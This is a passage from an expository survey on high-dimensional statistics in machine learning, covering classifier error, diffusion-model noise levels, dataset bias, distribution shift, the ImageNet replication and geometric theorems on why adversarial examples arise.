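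Donoho and Jin also give a method that works anywhere above the boundary without knowing β or r. It builds on an idea of the statistician John Tukey. He told of a young psychologist who was proud that 11 out of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce about 12.5. Donoho and Jin compare the share of significant coordinates with the share expected by chance at every level up to some maximum, and use the largest standardised excess. When r is below 1/4, the most informative values are those near twice the shift. Only a small fraction of the shifted coordinates reach such values, but an even smaller fraction of the unshifted ones do.

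### Classifiers that cannot add up the evidence

The right way to combine the coordinates depends on how the classes differ. In the mean example a linear classifier is ideal and the norm is nearly useless. In the variance example the reverse is true. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with one threshold, and any such sum is normally distributed with a variance only 5% larger in one class than in the other. Its best accuracy is 50.3%, even at d = 150,528, where a classifier based on the norm makes one error in 10¹¹.

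Cohen, Oz and Levi (2024), in *Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions*, studied classes with equal means and different covariance matrices, which they regard as a rough model of many real data sets. The ideal rule is then a quadratic function of the point, and they note that no linear network can approximate it, however deep. In one of their experiments with 100 coordinates, the i-th variance was proportional to i^(−1.2) in one class and i^(−1.3) in the other. Replacing d·ln²(1 + η) in the error formula above with the sum of the squared log-ratios of the variances gives an ideal accuracy of about 91%. A small network whose units square their inputs reached 91.1%.

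Cohen and colleagues also gave both classes the same set of variances, but along different random directions. This made the classes much easier to separate, and a network of the same kind classified 99.9% of new points correctly. Two classes can therefore have the same set of variances and still overlap very little.

### Noise levels in diffusion models

These calculations have a practical use in diffusion models. Early versions used a fixed list of noise levels. The sampler ran for a while at one level, and its result became the starting point for the next, lower level. Song and Ermon (2020), in *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models*, asked how far apart the levels should be.

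They simplified the problem to a data set with a single point. Adding noise of standard deviation σ to each of the d coordinates puts the noisy versions on a shell around that point, at a distance of about σ√d with a standard deviation of about σ/√2. At each noise level, the network trains only on points from the corresponding shell. If the shells of neighbouring levels do not overlap, the sampler gives the network points unlike any it was trained on at that level.

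The earlier recommendation for 32 by 32 pictures was ten levels between 1 and 0.01, each about 1.67 times the next. For d = 3,072 the radii of neighbouring shells then differ by more than 50 standard deviations, and Song and Ermon found zero overlap to numerical precision. They proposed a constant ratio between levels, chosen so that about half the points from each level fall within three standard deviations of the next higher level's typical radius. The ratio is then about 1.04 at d = 3,072 and 1.0055 at d = 150,528. They also raised the highest level for CIFAR-10 to 50, roughly the largest distance between two training pictures, so covering the range down to 0.01 takes about 220 levels. Even at this spacing, an ideal classifier could tell neighbouring levels apart with an error rate of about 6%.

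If the noise level can be estimated so accurately from a noisy picture, a network may not need it as an input. Sun, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?* (2025) by removing the input from several kinds of model. They calculated that, for a single data point and a true noise level t, the variance of the noise level given the noisy picture is about t²/(2d). At d = 3,072 the standard deviation is 1.3% of t, the same as the relative thickness of the shell. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results as FID scores, which measure how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

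| Model and sampler | FID with noise level | FID without |
|---|---|---|
| Flow matching, Euler | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| uEDM, designed to work without the input | 2.04 | 2.23 |
| EDM, Heun | 1.99 | 3.36 |
| iDDPM, random sampler | 3.13 | 5.51 |
| DDIM, deterministic sampler | 3.99 | 40.90 |

Most models lost a little quality, while flow matching, which learns a velocity that carries noise to data, improved with this sampler. Only DDIM with a deterministic sampler failed badly. In *The Geometry of Noise*, Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar (2026) attribute such failures to a step used in sampling from models that predict the noise. The sampler divides the model's output by the current noise scale, so a small error about the noise level becomes a large one as the scale approaches zero. Sampling with velocity prediction doesn't require this division.

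They also varied the dimension by placing points from two concentric circles in spaces of 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions. In two dimensions, networks that were not given the noise level generated diffuse, noisy samples, because the shells for different noise levels overlap. In 128 dimensions, even the noise-predicting model produced clean circles.

Real images, unlike a single point, vary in ways that could be mistaken for noise. In *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by assuming that the data have a low intrinsic dimension k, defined as one plus the logarithm of the number of tiny balls needed to cover them. Most directions then contain almost nothing but noise. They prove that the squared relative error in the inferred precision, 1/σ², is of order 1/d + k²/d². On photographs of faces and bedrooms,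 their networks removed noise equally well with and without the noise level as an input.

Shen (2026), in *A statistical theory for blind denoising*, proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, even if it is given the exact distribution of clean pictures. The term k²/d² comes from data whose spread varies at random in a way that looks like a change in noise, and it dominates once k exceeds √d. Low intrinsic dimension is sufficient for a small error but not necessary. For strongly log-concave data, whose log-density curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the error is of order 1/d even when the data fill all d dimensions, because the norm of such data varies little. In the worst case, the clean data are Gaussian with an unknown overall scale, so they look exactly like added noise and no number of coordinates is enough to separate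 the two.

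## What a trained classifier makes of small differences

Unlike the ideal classifier, a trained one has to estimate both distributions from examples. Its estimation errors, like the differences between the classes, are small in each coordinate but add up over thousands.

### Learning the difference from n examples

Suppose two classes of Gaussian points have variance 1 in every coordinate and means that differ by a vector Δ. The ideal classifier projects a point onto Δ and has an error rate of Φ(−‖Δ‖/2). If the means are unknown, a classifier can average n examples of each class and give a new point the label of the nearer average. This mean-difference rule projects the point onto D, the difference between the two averages, instead of onto Δ.

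Each coordinate of an average has variance 1/n, so each coordinate of D has an error with variance 2/n. The squared errors add up to about 2d/n over all d coordinates, and the error vector is nearly perpendicular to Δ. By Pythagoras's theorem,

‖D‖² ≈ ‖Δ‖² + 2d/n

A new point from the first class lies at Δ/2 from the midpoint of the two averages, give or take its own noise and a little estimation error. Its inner product with D has mean ‖Δ‖²/2 and a standard deviation of about ‖D‖. The rule is wrong when the inner product is negative, so its error rate is about

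Φ(−½‖Δ‖² / √(‖Δ‖² + 2d/n))

The formula is the ideal error rate with ‖Δ‖ multiplied by the cosine of the angle between Δ and D. The table gives the rule's error rate when the means are 6 apart. At that distance, the ideal classifier makes one error in 740 (0.1%) in any dimension.

| Examples per class | d = 100 | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 24% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 3.4% | 37% |
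| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

With ten examples per class in 150,528 dimensions, D is at an angle of 88 degrees to Δ, and the rule does little better than chance on new examples, even though the classes are almost perfectly separable. It still labels all 20 of its training examples correctly. Each training example's noise is part of its class average, which shifts the example's inner product with D toward the correct class by about d/n, or 15,000, while the standard deviation of that inner product is about 174.

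A classifier trained on these ten examples needs the means to be about 29 apart for a 1% error rate, compared with 4.65 for a classifier that uses the true Δ. When d is much larger than n, the required distance grows like the fourth root of d/n.

No other rule does better on average if Δ is equally likely to point in any direction. Knowing what kind of difference to expect helps enormously, though. If two classes differ by 5% in variance at d = 150,528, their shells are so far apart that someone who decides in advance to use only the norm can set a threshold halfway between the norms of one example from each class and almost never be wrong.

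In the problem Cohen and colleagues studied, where the classes have equal means and different covariance matrices, the deviation from the ideal rule shrinks like √(d/n). Their small network, which nearly matched the ideal rule, was trained on 200,000 points in only 100 dimensions.

### Noise accumulation

Statisticians met this problem in gene-activity data. Ronald Fisher's classical linear rule, introduced in 1936, also corrects for correlations, using the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix. In 3,072 dimensions that matrix has 4.7 million separate entries to estimate, and it has no inverse if there are fewer examples than coordinates. In 2004 Peter Bickel and Elizaveta Levina showed that in high dimensions Fisher's rule can do much worse than the "independence rule", which ignores the correlations.

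Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, showed that the independence rule can fail too. Their formula for Gaussian classes of equal size reduces to the one above. They also proved that in the worst case the independence rule does no better than guessing unless ‖Δ‖²·√(n/d) exceeds some constant, with Δ measured in standard deviations. A coordinate that doesn't differ between the classes adds nothing to ‖Δ‖² but adds 2/n to the squared estimation error. They call this noise accumulation. An ideal classifier gives such a coordinate no weight, so the coordinate doesn't reduce its accuracy.

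In one of Fan and Fan's simulations, about 90 of 4,500 features differed between the classes, most of them only slightly, and there were 30 training examples per class. The independence rule with all 4,500 features was wrong 25% of the time. Fan and Fan then ranked the features by the t-statistic, the difference between the two class averages divided by its standard error, and kept only the top ones. Their method chose about 30 features on average and was wrong 1.5% of the time. Projecting the data onto a random direction gave an error rate of 49.9%.

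The same method did well on real tumour samples. It distinguished two kinds of leukaemia using 11 of 7,129 genes, with one error in 34 test samples. It distinguished two cancers using 31 of 12,533 genes, with seven errors in 149. Selecting genes works here because the difference is large in a few of them. If the difference were small in every gene, as in the example with a shift of 0.05 in every coordinate, discarding genes would discard most of the evidence.

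### Separating one point from millions

High dimension also makes it almost always possible to separate a given point from an entire large random sample with a flat boundary. The reason is easiest to see for standard Gaussian points. When the sample is projected onto the direction of the chosen point x, each projection is a standard normal draw, while x sits at ‖x‖, which is about 10 for d = 100. Another point would have to be a ten-standard-deviation outlier to reach x.

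Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, proved this for points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1. In high dimensions, nearly every point x has norm above r, for any fixed r below 1. A flat boundary perpendicular to x at distance r from the centre then separates x from every point outside the cap beyond it. That cap fits inside half a ball of radius √(1 − r²), so another random point falls in it with probability at most ½(1 − r²)^(d/2), where d is the dimension. With r = 1/√2 and d = 100, this is less than one in 10¹⁵. With probability 99%, x can therefore be separated from 22 trillion other points, and with the same probability each of 2.7 million points can be separated from all the rest.

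Their second theorem covers points with independent coordinates between 0 and 1, not necessarily with the same distribution, whose variances all exceed some σ². One point is separable from the others, except with probability q, if the total number of points is below

(q/3) · e^(dσ⁴/2)

For uniform coordinates and q = 1%, the bound allows only 143 points at d = 3,072 but more than 10²²⁴ at d = 150,528. It is far from tight because it uses only the range and variance of each coordinate.

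Independence is a strong assumption, and Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues replaced it with weaker ones in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018). Their theorems cover log-concave distributions and, more generally, distributions that put little probability on any set of very small volume. They credit the Gaussian case to David Donoho and Jared Tanner (2009). They also stress that the data must be "genuinely" high-dimensional, which having many coordinates doesn't guarantee. For example, points near a three-dimensional flat surface are no easier to separate than points in ordinary space, however many coordinates they have.

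Gorban and colleagues want to use the result to repair AI systems without retraining them. When a system makes a mistake, they add a linear rule that separates that input from the ones the system handled correctly, and overrides the output for any input on the mistake's side of the boundary. They report removing errors from a pedestrian detector this way with almost no effect on its other detections.

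The theorems guarantee that such a rule doesn't affect the correct cases, but not that it catches the next mistake. If mistakes were independent draws from the same distribution as everything else, the next one would almost certainly fall on the same side of the boundary as the correct cases, for the same reason. The rule can generalise only if mistakes of one kind lie close together.

### Naming the dataset

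The calculations above are for Gaussians. To see whether networks pick up slight differences between collections of real photographs, one can train a network to identify which collection a picture came from. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced this test in 2011 and found that the collections of the time were easy to tell apart. Liu and He repeated it in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) with three much larger and more varied collections: YFCC (100 million pictures from the photo site Flickr), CC (12 million from the web) and DataComp (a billion from the web).

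Liu and He trained a standard image network on a million pictures from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. The network identified the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty volunteers, all machine-learning researchers, averaged 45.4%, with unlimited time to browse the labelled training pictures. As a control, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three sets. A network could memorise which set each training picture belonged to when there were few enough of them, but on new pictures it was right about a third of the time.

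The accuracy on new pictures is a lower bound on the ideal classifier's accuracy, so the three distributions must differ considerably, but it doesn't show how they differ. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed part of the information from every picture and trained a new network on what was left.

| Input to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 82.0% |
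| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Coarse structure only | 70.4% |
| A paragraph describing the picture | 66.1% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

The evidence is spread over nearly every aspect of a picture, and much of it is redundant. The written descriptions show that the collections differ in subject matter. For example, YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp has many digital graphics.

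Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that most of the accuracy comes from resizing. The collections contain pictures of different original sizes, and scaling them all to 224 by 224 pixels leaves traces that depend on the original size. When they gave trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. Shrinking every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarging it again lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 70%, though this also destroys real detail.

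They then used features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels to ignore changes of scale and cropping, to sort the pictures into three clusters. The clusters matched the collections only 47% of the time, so they conclude that the collections barely differ in content.

The textures are convincing evidence that size matters. The clustering result is only weak evidence that content doesn't, because clustering finds the largest groupings in the data, such as animals and buildings, and can miss a difference spread thinly over many directions. For example, two Gaussian classes with means 6 apart in 150,528 dimensions would not show up as clusters, though a classifier given the direction between the means would almost never confuse them. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a linear classifier on the same DINOv2 features, and it was right 67% of the time.

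### From detectable to harmful

A difference that a detector can find may not affect a classifier trained for another task. Under a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, contrast this with a concept shift, in which the correct label changes. In their regression model, a strong enough concept shift makes additional training data harmful, because the model learns the outdated relationship more thoroughly.

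A covariate shift changes the probability of the inputs a fixed classifier gets wrong, but not which inputs those are. The error rate can therefore change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions, and a shift that is completely undetectable cannot change it at all. If the best possible detector can tell old inputs from new ones 51% of the time, the distance is 0.02, and no classifier's error rate can change by more than two percentage points.

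A shift in the data can be easy to detect without changing a classifier's output. Suppose the correct label depends only on the sign of the first coordinate, and a classifier uses only that coordinate. Now add 0.05 to each of the other 150,527 coordinates, which have variance 1. An ideal detector distinguishes the original points from the shifted ones with about one error in 10²², but the classifier gives every point the same score and label as before.

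A shift in the data can ruin accuracy even when each coordinate, taken alone, keeps the same distribution. Let the first coordinate be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let its sign again be the correct label. In the training data the second coordinate is always three times the first, so a classifier that adds the two coordinates gets +4 or −4 and is always right. In the new data the second coordinate is always minus three times the first. The sum is then −2 when the label is positive and +2 when it is negative, so the classifier is always wrong. Only the relationship between the coordinates has changed, so a classifier that relied on the first coordinate alone would be as accurate as before.

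A shift's effect on a classifier depends on how far it moves the score. For a linear score w·x with ‖w‖ = 1, a shift by a vector s moves the score by w·s. If s points in a random direction, this is typically about ‖s‖/√d. In 150,528 dimensions, a random shift of length 19.4, the same length as the harmless one above, moves the score by about 0.05. Most detectable shifts in random directions therefore barely affect a given linear classifier. But real shifts don't point in random directions, and classifiers use whatever features correlated with the label in training.

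The second coordinate in the example behaves like the background of a photograph. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* reports experiments with composite pictures in which only the choice of background for each class varied.

The least favourable pairing lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points compared with random pairings, and *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) found nearly the same drop on a new set of photographs.

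When two large photo collections were easier to tell apart, a network trained on one tended to do worse on the other. The collections had no common labels, so Liu and He trained networks to recognise altered copies of the same picture and measured the loss, where lower is better. A network always did best on the collection it was trained on. DataComp and a similar collection, LAION, were the hardest pair to tell apart, and a network trained on DataComp did almost as well on LAION as one trained on LAION (a loss of 1.80 against 1.78). A network trained on YFCC had a loss of 2.76 on LAION.

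### Why reweighting fails

A standard remedy for covariate shift is to give each training example x the weight q(x)/p(x), where p is the density of the training inputs and q that of the new ones. Examples that are more common in the new data than in the training data then count for more. With unlimited data, and if p is positive wherever q is, the weighted average of the errors on the training distribution equals the error rate on the new one.

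With limited data, the variance of the weights matters. Suppose every coordinate is normal with variance 1 and its mean shifts from 0 to δ. One coordinate contributes a factor e^(δx − δ²/2) to the weight. Under the training distribution this factor has mean 1, and its square has mean e^(δ²). The coordinates are independent, so the mean squared weight is

e^(dδ²)

and the variance of the weights is one less than that. It grows exponentially with d. As a rule of thumb, n weighted examples are worth about n/e^(dδ²) unweighted ones. For δ = 0.05 and d = 3,072, the divisor is about 2,200, so 60,000 training pictures are worth about 28. At d = 150,528 it is about 10¹⁶³, and no data set is large enough.

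The weights average 1 only because extremely rare points have enormous weights. At d = 150,528, a typical training point has a weight of about 10⁻⁸². The points that should count lie in a region the training sample never reaches, so knowing both densities exactly doesn't help.

Reweighting can still work on a few well-chosen features. In the harmless example above, the first coordinate is the only one that matters and its distribution doesn't change, so weights based on it would all equal 1. Choosing the features requires knowing which parts of the shift affect the label or the classifier, and a detector doesn't identify them.

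### The ImageNet replication

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have used to compare image classifiers since about 2010. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected Flickr pictures uploaded in the same period and paid crowd workers to pick out those that showed the named class. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10 from the larger collection it came from.

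Every classifier was less accurate on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 new pictures, chance accounts for about one point of that drop.

Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures rather than to overfitting to the old test sets, which researchers had reused for years while tuning their models. Overfitting should have made later models lose more than earlier ones, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one (1.7 on CIFAR-10).

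They illustrate this with a simple model. Each classifier has a skill s, each picture has a difficulty drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the classifier labels the picture correctly with probability Φ(s − difficulty). Its accuracy on a whole test set is then Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). A harder test set lowers every accuracy but does not change how the classifiers rank.

Recht and colleagues assembled three test sets from the same pool of candidate pictures, all with correct labels. The difficulty of the sets depended heavily on how they used the crowd workers' answers. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who said that it showed the class.

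| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so a picture's measured selection frequency depended partly on luck. The original pictures had already passed a strict filter, whereas the Flickr candidates included many poor ones. A high-scoring candidate was therefore more likely to have been lucky than an original with the same score. In their analogy, some fair coins will land heads ten times out of ten, as two-headed coins do, but they won't keep doing so.

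When 40 new workers judged each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the supposedly matched ones. After correcting for this difference, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute the drop in accuracy to the scoring. Many pictures show several objects, but the test accepts only one label. When they allowed each of 315 models as many guesses as a picture has valid labels, the gap between the two test sets shrank substantially. They cite an earlier estimate that 30.0% of pictures in the original set and 34.4% in the new one have several valid labels. The larger share alone can account for at most 4.4 points of the drop, so such pictures would also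 have to be harder in the new set to explain most of it.

Under each of these explanations, the two sets of pictures differ and the old accuracies did not come from overfitting. The explanations differ on whether the lower scores show a weakness in the classifiers. A lower score is not a sign of brittleness if the new test is also harder for people. Recht and colleagues gave people the CIFAR-10 pictures that were hardest for the models, and found no significant difference in people's accuracy between the old and new ones.

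The drop also shows that a harmful shift need not be easy to detect. If a classifier's error rate differs by 11.7 points between two sets of labelled pictures, the total variation distance between them is at least 0.117. That guarantees only that an ideal detector, given a picture and its label, could tell which set it came from at least 56% of the time.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) found a correlation of 0.99 between accuracies on the old and new ImageNet tests, but only about 0.6 for sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult pictures. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes two newer alternatives to ImageNet, LAIONet and ImageNot, where accuracies again fell sharply but the rankings held. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) still attributes the original drops in accuracy largely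 to distribution shift.

Language models differ because test questions circulate on the web and can end up in the training data. *VeRA* (2026) compared 16 models on existing problems and newly generated variants. For problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, average accuracy was 14.2 points lower on the variants, and every model did worse. The drop was half as large for the more recent AIME, and there was no clear drop for problems that were easy or had circulated less. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found base models, which are trained only to predict text, that reproduced whole test questions and reference answers that were not in the input. For these models, a lower score on new questions may reflect memorised answers to the old ones as well as a change in difficulty.

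## The argument that adversarial examples are inevitable

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to see. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) traces the first demonstrations to two groups in 2013 and describes a series of later defences that stronger attacks soon broke. Because defences kept failing, some researchers began to suspect that the cause was the geometry of high-dimensional data, not a flaw in particular networks. In 2018 several groups proved theorems based on this idea.

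### Random and chosen directions

Classifiers that fail on tiny, deliberately chosen changes usually tolerate much larger random ones. Consider a linear classifier that computes a score w·x with ‖w‖ = 1, and an image at distance r from its flat boundary. The shortest step across the boundary has length r and points along w. A random step typically moves the image along w by only about 1/√d of the step's length, so it must be about r√d long to cross. At d = 150,528, this is 388 times the length of the shortest step. Random noise ten times as long as the shortest step would cross the boundary with probability less than 10^-300.

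Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the cases in between. An attacker picks the best change available within a random subspace of m dimensions. The part of w that lies in this subspace has length close to √(m/d), by the same concentration that makes random projection work, so the shortest successful change has length about

r · √(d/m)

If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a step only ten times as long as r. An attack can therefore be almost entirely random and still succeed with a small change.

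For curved boundaries and large m, Fawzi and colleagues proved the same formula to within a factor of about 1.5, if the boundary between any two neighbouring classes is flat enough. They measure flatness by the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it. For m = d/100, the ball's radius must be at least 500 times r. This condition is hard to check in thousands of dimensions, so they tested the formula directly on four networks that classified handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures and ImageNet photographs. For every m from d down to d/100, the measured distance was on average between 100% and 110% of the predicted distance.

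So a photograph can lie very close to the boundary and still keep its label under almost any random noise. The formula does not explain why the boundary is so close.

### From a small error rate to nearby errors

The argument that it has to be close runs as follows.

1. The classifier makes some mistakes, so its error region has a probability p above zero.
2. The data distribution concentrates, so enlarging any set of probability p by a short distance ε gives a set that holds most of the probability.
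3. Most inputs therefore lie within ε of an input that the classifier gets wrong.
4. A change of length ε is too small to matter to a person.

Step 3 follows mathematically from steps 1 and 2. Step 2 is an assumption about the data, and step 4 is a judgement about perception.

If the data are standard Gaussian and a classifier has error rate p, the isoperimetric inequality implies that at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε) of inputs lies within ε of an error. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error and at least 99% lie within 4.65. The typical norm at d = 150,528 is 388, so a change of 0.6% of the norm is enough to reach an error from at least half of all inputs.

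| Error rate | Half of all inputs lie within | 99% lie within | First distance as a share of the norm at d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.61 | 0.33% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 | 0.60% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.42 | 0.80% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 | 1.5% |

The distance grows slowly as accuracy improves. To double it from 2.33 to 4.65, a classifier has to cut its error rate from 1% to less than two in a million.

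These distances are the best case for the classifier, and it reaches them only if its errors fill a half-space. If it instead errs on the 1% of points with the largest norms, a typical point is only about 1.6 from an error, because the shell is so thin.

These distances are the same in every dimension, while the typical norm grows like √d. For data rescaled to norm 1, the distance to the nearest error therefore shrinks like 1/√d.

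### Two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the argument on data whose distribution they knew exactly. The points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point comes from. A threshold on the norm separates the two spheres perfectly.

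They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Then they searched for mistakes by starting from random points on the inner sphere and taking small steps in the direction that most increased the network's training loss. After each step, they rescaled the point to norm 1, which kept it on the sphere, so its correct label never changed. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. Two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

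The errors were on the sphere itself, where the data lie. This was evidence against the view, held by some researchers at the time, that adversarial examples arise only because attacks push inputs off that region. The same search found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions.

Gilmer and colleagues explain the result with Lévy's inequality. If a classifier has error rate p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

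−Φ⁻¹(p)/√d

whatever the classifier. For d = 500 and p = 1% this is 0.10. They trained 60 networks (three designs, five sizes of training set and four runs of each) and measured the error rate and the average distance several times during training. The distances were always close to the bound, for a network with eight layers and 29 million parameters as well as for much simpler ones. The networks' errors were about as far from typical points as errors of that total probability can be.

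The very accurate network in the first experiment fell short of the bound. A cap-shaped error region at an average distance of 0.18 would have a probability of about 3 in 100,000 and would have caused about 300 mistakes among the ten million test points from the inner sphere, but the network made none. Its error rate was low enough to allow an average distance of 0.22 or more, so in this case geometry explains most of the closeness of the errors, but not all of it.

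A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so near. Its hidden units square their inputs, so after a rotation of the axes it computes

α₁x₁² + … + α₅₀₀x₅₀₀²

and compares the sum with 1. It is perfect exactly when every α lies between 1/1.69, or 0.59, and 1. Trained on a million points, the network had at least 325 of its 500 coefficients outside this range, but its estimated error rate was at most 10^(−11). On the inner sphere each squared coordinate averages 1/500, so for a random point the sum is close to the average of the α's, and coefficients that are too large cancel those that are too small. An attacker moves the point towards an axis whose coefficient is above 1, where nothing cancels.

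With unlimited training data, the same network learned coefficients that were all in the right range and had no adversarial examples, so such examples are avoidable in this task. The theorem implies only that a classifier that still makes mistakes has one near most points, and that it can increase the distance to the nearest mistake only by making far fewer mistakes.

### Other distributions that concentrate

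Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that the argument needs only a bound on the concentration function α(ε), not an exact isoperimetric inequality, which is rarely available. The function α(ε) is the largest probability that can remain outside a set of probability at least 1/2 after the set is enlarged to include every point within distance ε.

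Let the error region E have probability p, and choose a distance b₁ with α(b₁) < p. Let S be the set of points farther than b₁ from E. If S had probability 1/2 or more, the points within b₁ of S would have probability at least 1 − α(b₁), which is more than 1 − p, so some of them would be in E. But no point of E is that close to S. So S has probability below 1/2, and the points within b₁ of E have probability above 1/2. The points within b₁ + b₂ of E therefore have probability at least 1 − α(b₂).

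Mahloujifar and colleagues apply this to Lévy families, which are sequences of spaces that concentrate more sharply as the dimension d grows. Examples include spheres, Gaussians, solid cubes and balls, rotation matrices, random permutations, and lists of independent items under Hamming distance. If distances are scaled so that typical ones are about 1, a classifier with a fixed error rate on any of these spaces has errors within a distance of order 1/√d of nearly every input. For a list of d items, this means changing on the order of √d of them.

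Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) calculated in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that if a classifier has an error rate of 1% on strings of d coin tosses, changing about 1.17√d of the tosses is enough to cause an error on half of all strings. That is 65 tosses when d is 3,072 and 454 when d is 150,528.

The Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits theorem now extends the argument to every isotropic log-concave distribution, though with a weaker bound. The average distance to an error region of probability 1% is at most 26, by the bound derived from the theorem earlier. That is about 7% of the norm at d = 150,528, compared with 0.6% for a Gaussian.

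Mahloujifar and colleagues also apply the inequality to the training set, which is a list of independent items. Suppose a learning method that uses no randomness would misclassify a particular test picture for 1% of all possible training sets. With probability 99%, an attacker who sees the actual set of 60,000 examples can then cause that mistake by replacing at most 743 of them with other correctly labelled ones. As with the other theorems, the proof shows that the change exists but gives no practical way to find it.

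### Three definitions

Whether these theorems make adversarial examples inevitable depends on how they are defined. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions in the literature. Let x be the original input and x′ the altered one.

| Definition | x′ is adversarial if the classifier's label for it differs from | For a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | the correct label of x′ | there are no adversarial examples |
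| Prediction change | the classifier's label for x | they exist wherever the correct label changes nearby |
| Corrupted instance | the correct label of x | they exist wherever the correct label changes nearby |

The definitions agree if the classifier is right about x and the alteration is too small to change the correct label. Researchers usually assume both conditions hold for photographs, but they cannot assume this in a theorem about all classifiers on a Gaussian or a cube.

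Suppose the data are standard Gaussian, the correct label is the sign of the first coordinate, and the classifier gets every point right. Half of all points lie within 0.67 of a point with the other label, and 99% lie within 2.58. Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, this classifier is badly vulnerable in high dimensions. But each altered point has crossed into the other class and the classifier labels it correctly, so the classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition.

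The error-region definition is sometimes the stricter one. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that return "yes" when certain tosses in a list are all heads. Suppose the correct rule depends on ten tosses, and the classifier wrongly requires those ten and 90 others to be heads. It errs on only about one list in 1,000. Making it return "yes" typically requires turning about 50 tails into heads, so it looks robust by the other two definitions. But turning the five or so tails among the ten relevant tosses into heads makes "yes" the correct answer while the classifier still returns "no", so an error is only about five changes away.

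The error-region definition oddly counts a picture of a frog as adversarial if it has been altered until it really shows a truck and the classifier still labels it a frog. To rule this out, one has to apply the argument to one class at a time, as Gilmer and colleagues did with the inner sphere. The assumption is then that pictures of frogs concentrate, which is different from assuming that all pictures together do.

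The first two theorems above, for spheres and for Lévy families, show that if a classifier makes errors, most inputs are close to its error region. The next two show that any classifier, even one that makes no errors, changes its label near most inputs.

### Pictures from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use prediction change. They assume that pictures come from a smooth generator, a function g that turns a standard Gaussian point z with k coordinates into a picture. Smoothness means that a small move in z makes only a limited change to the picture. Since each z produces a picture, a classifier of pictures also divides the Gaussian space of z into regions, and the isoperimetric inequality applies there.

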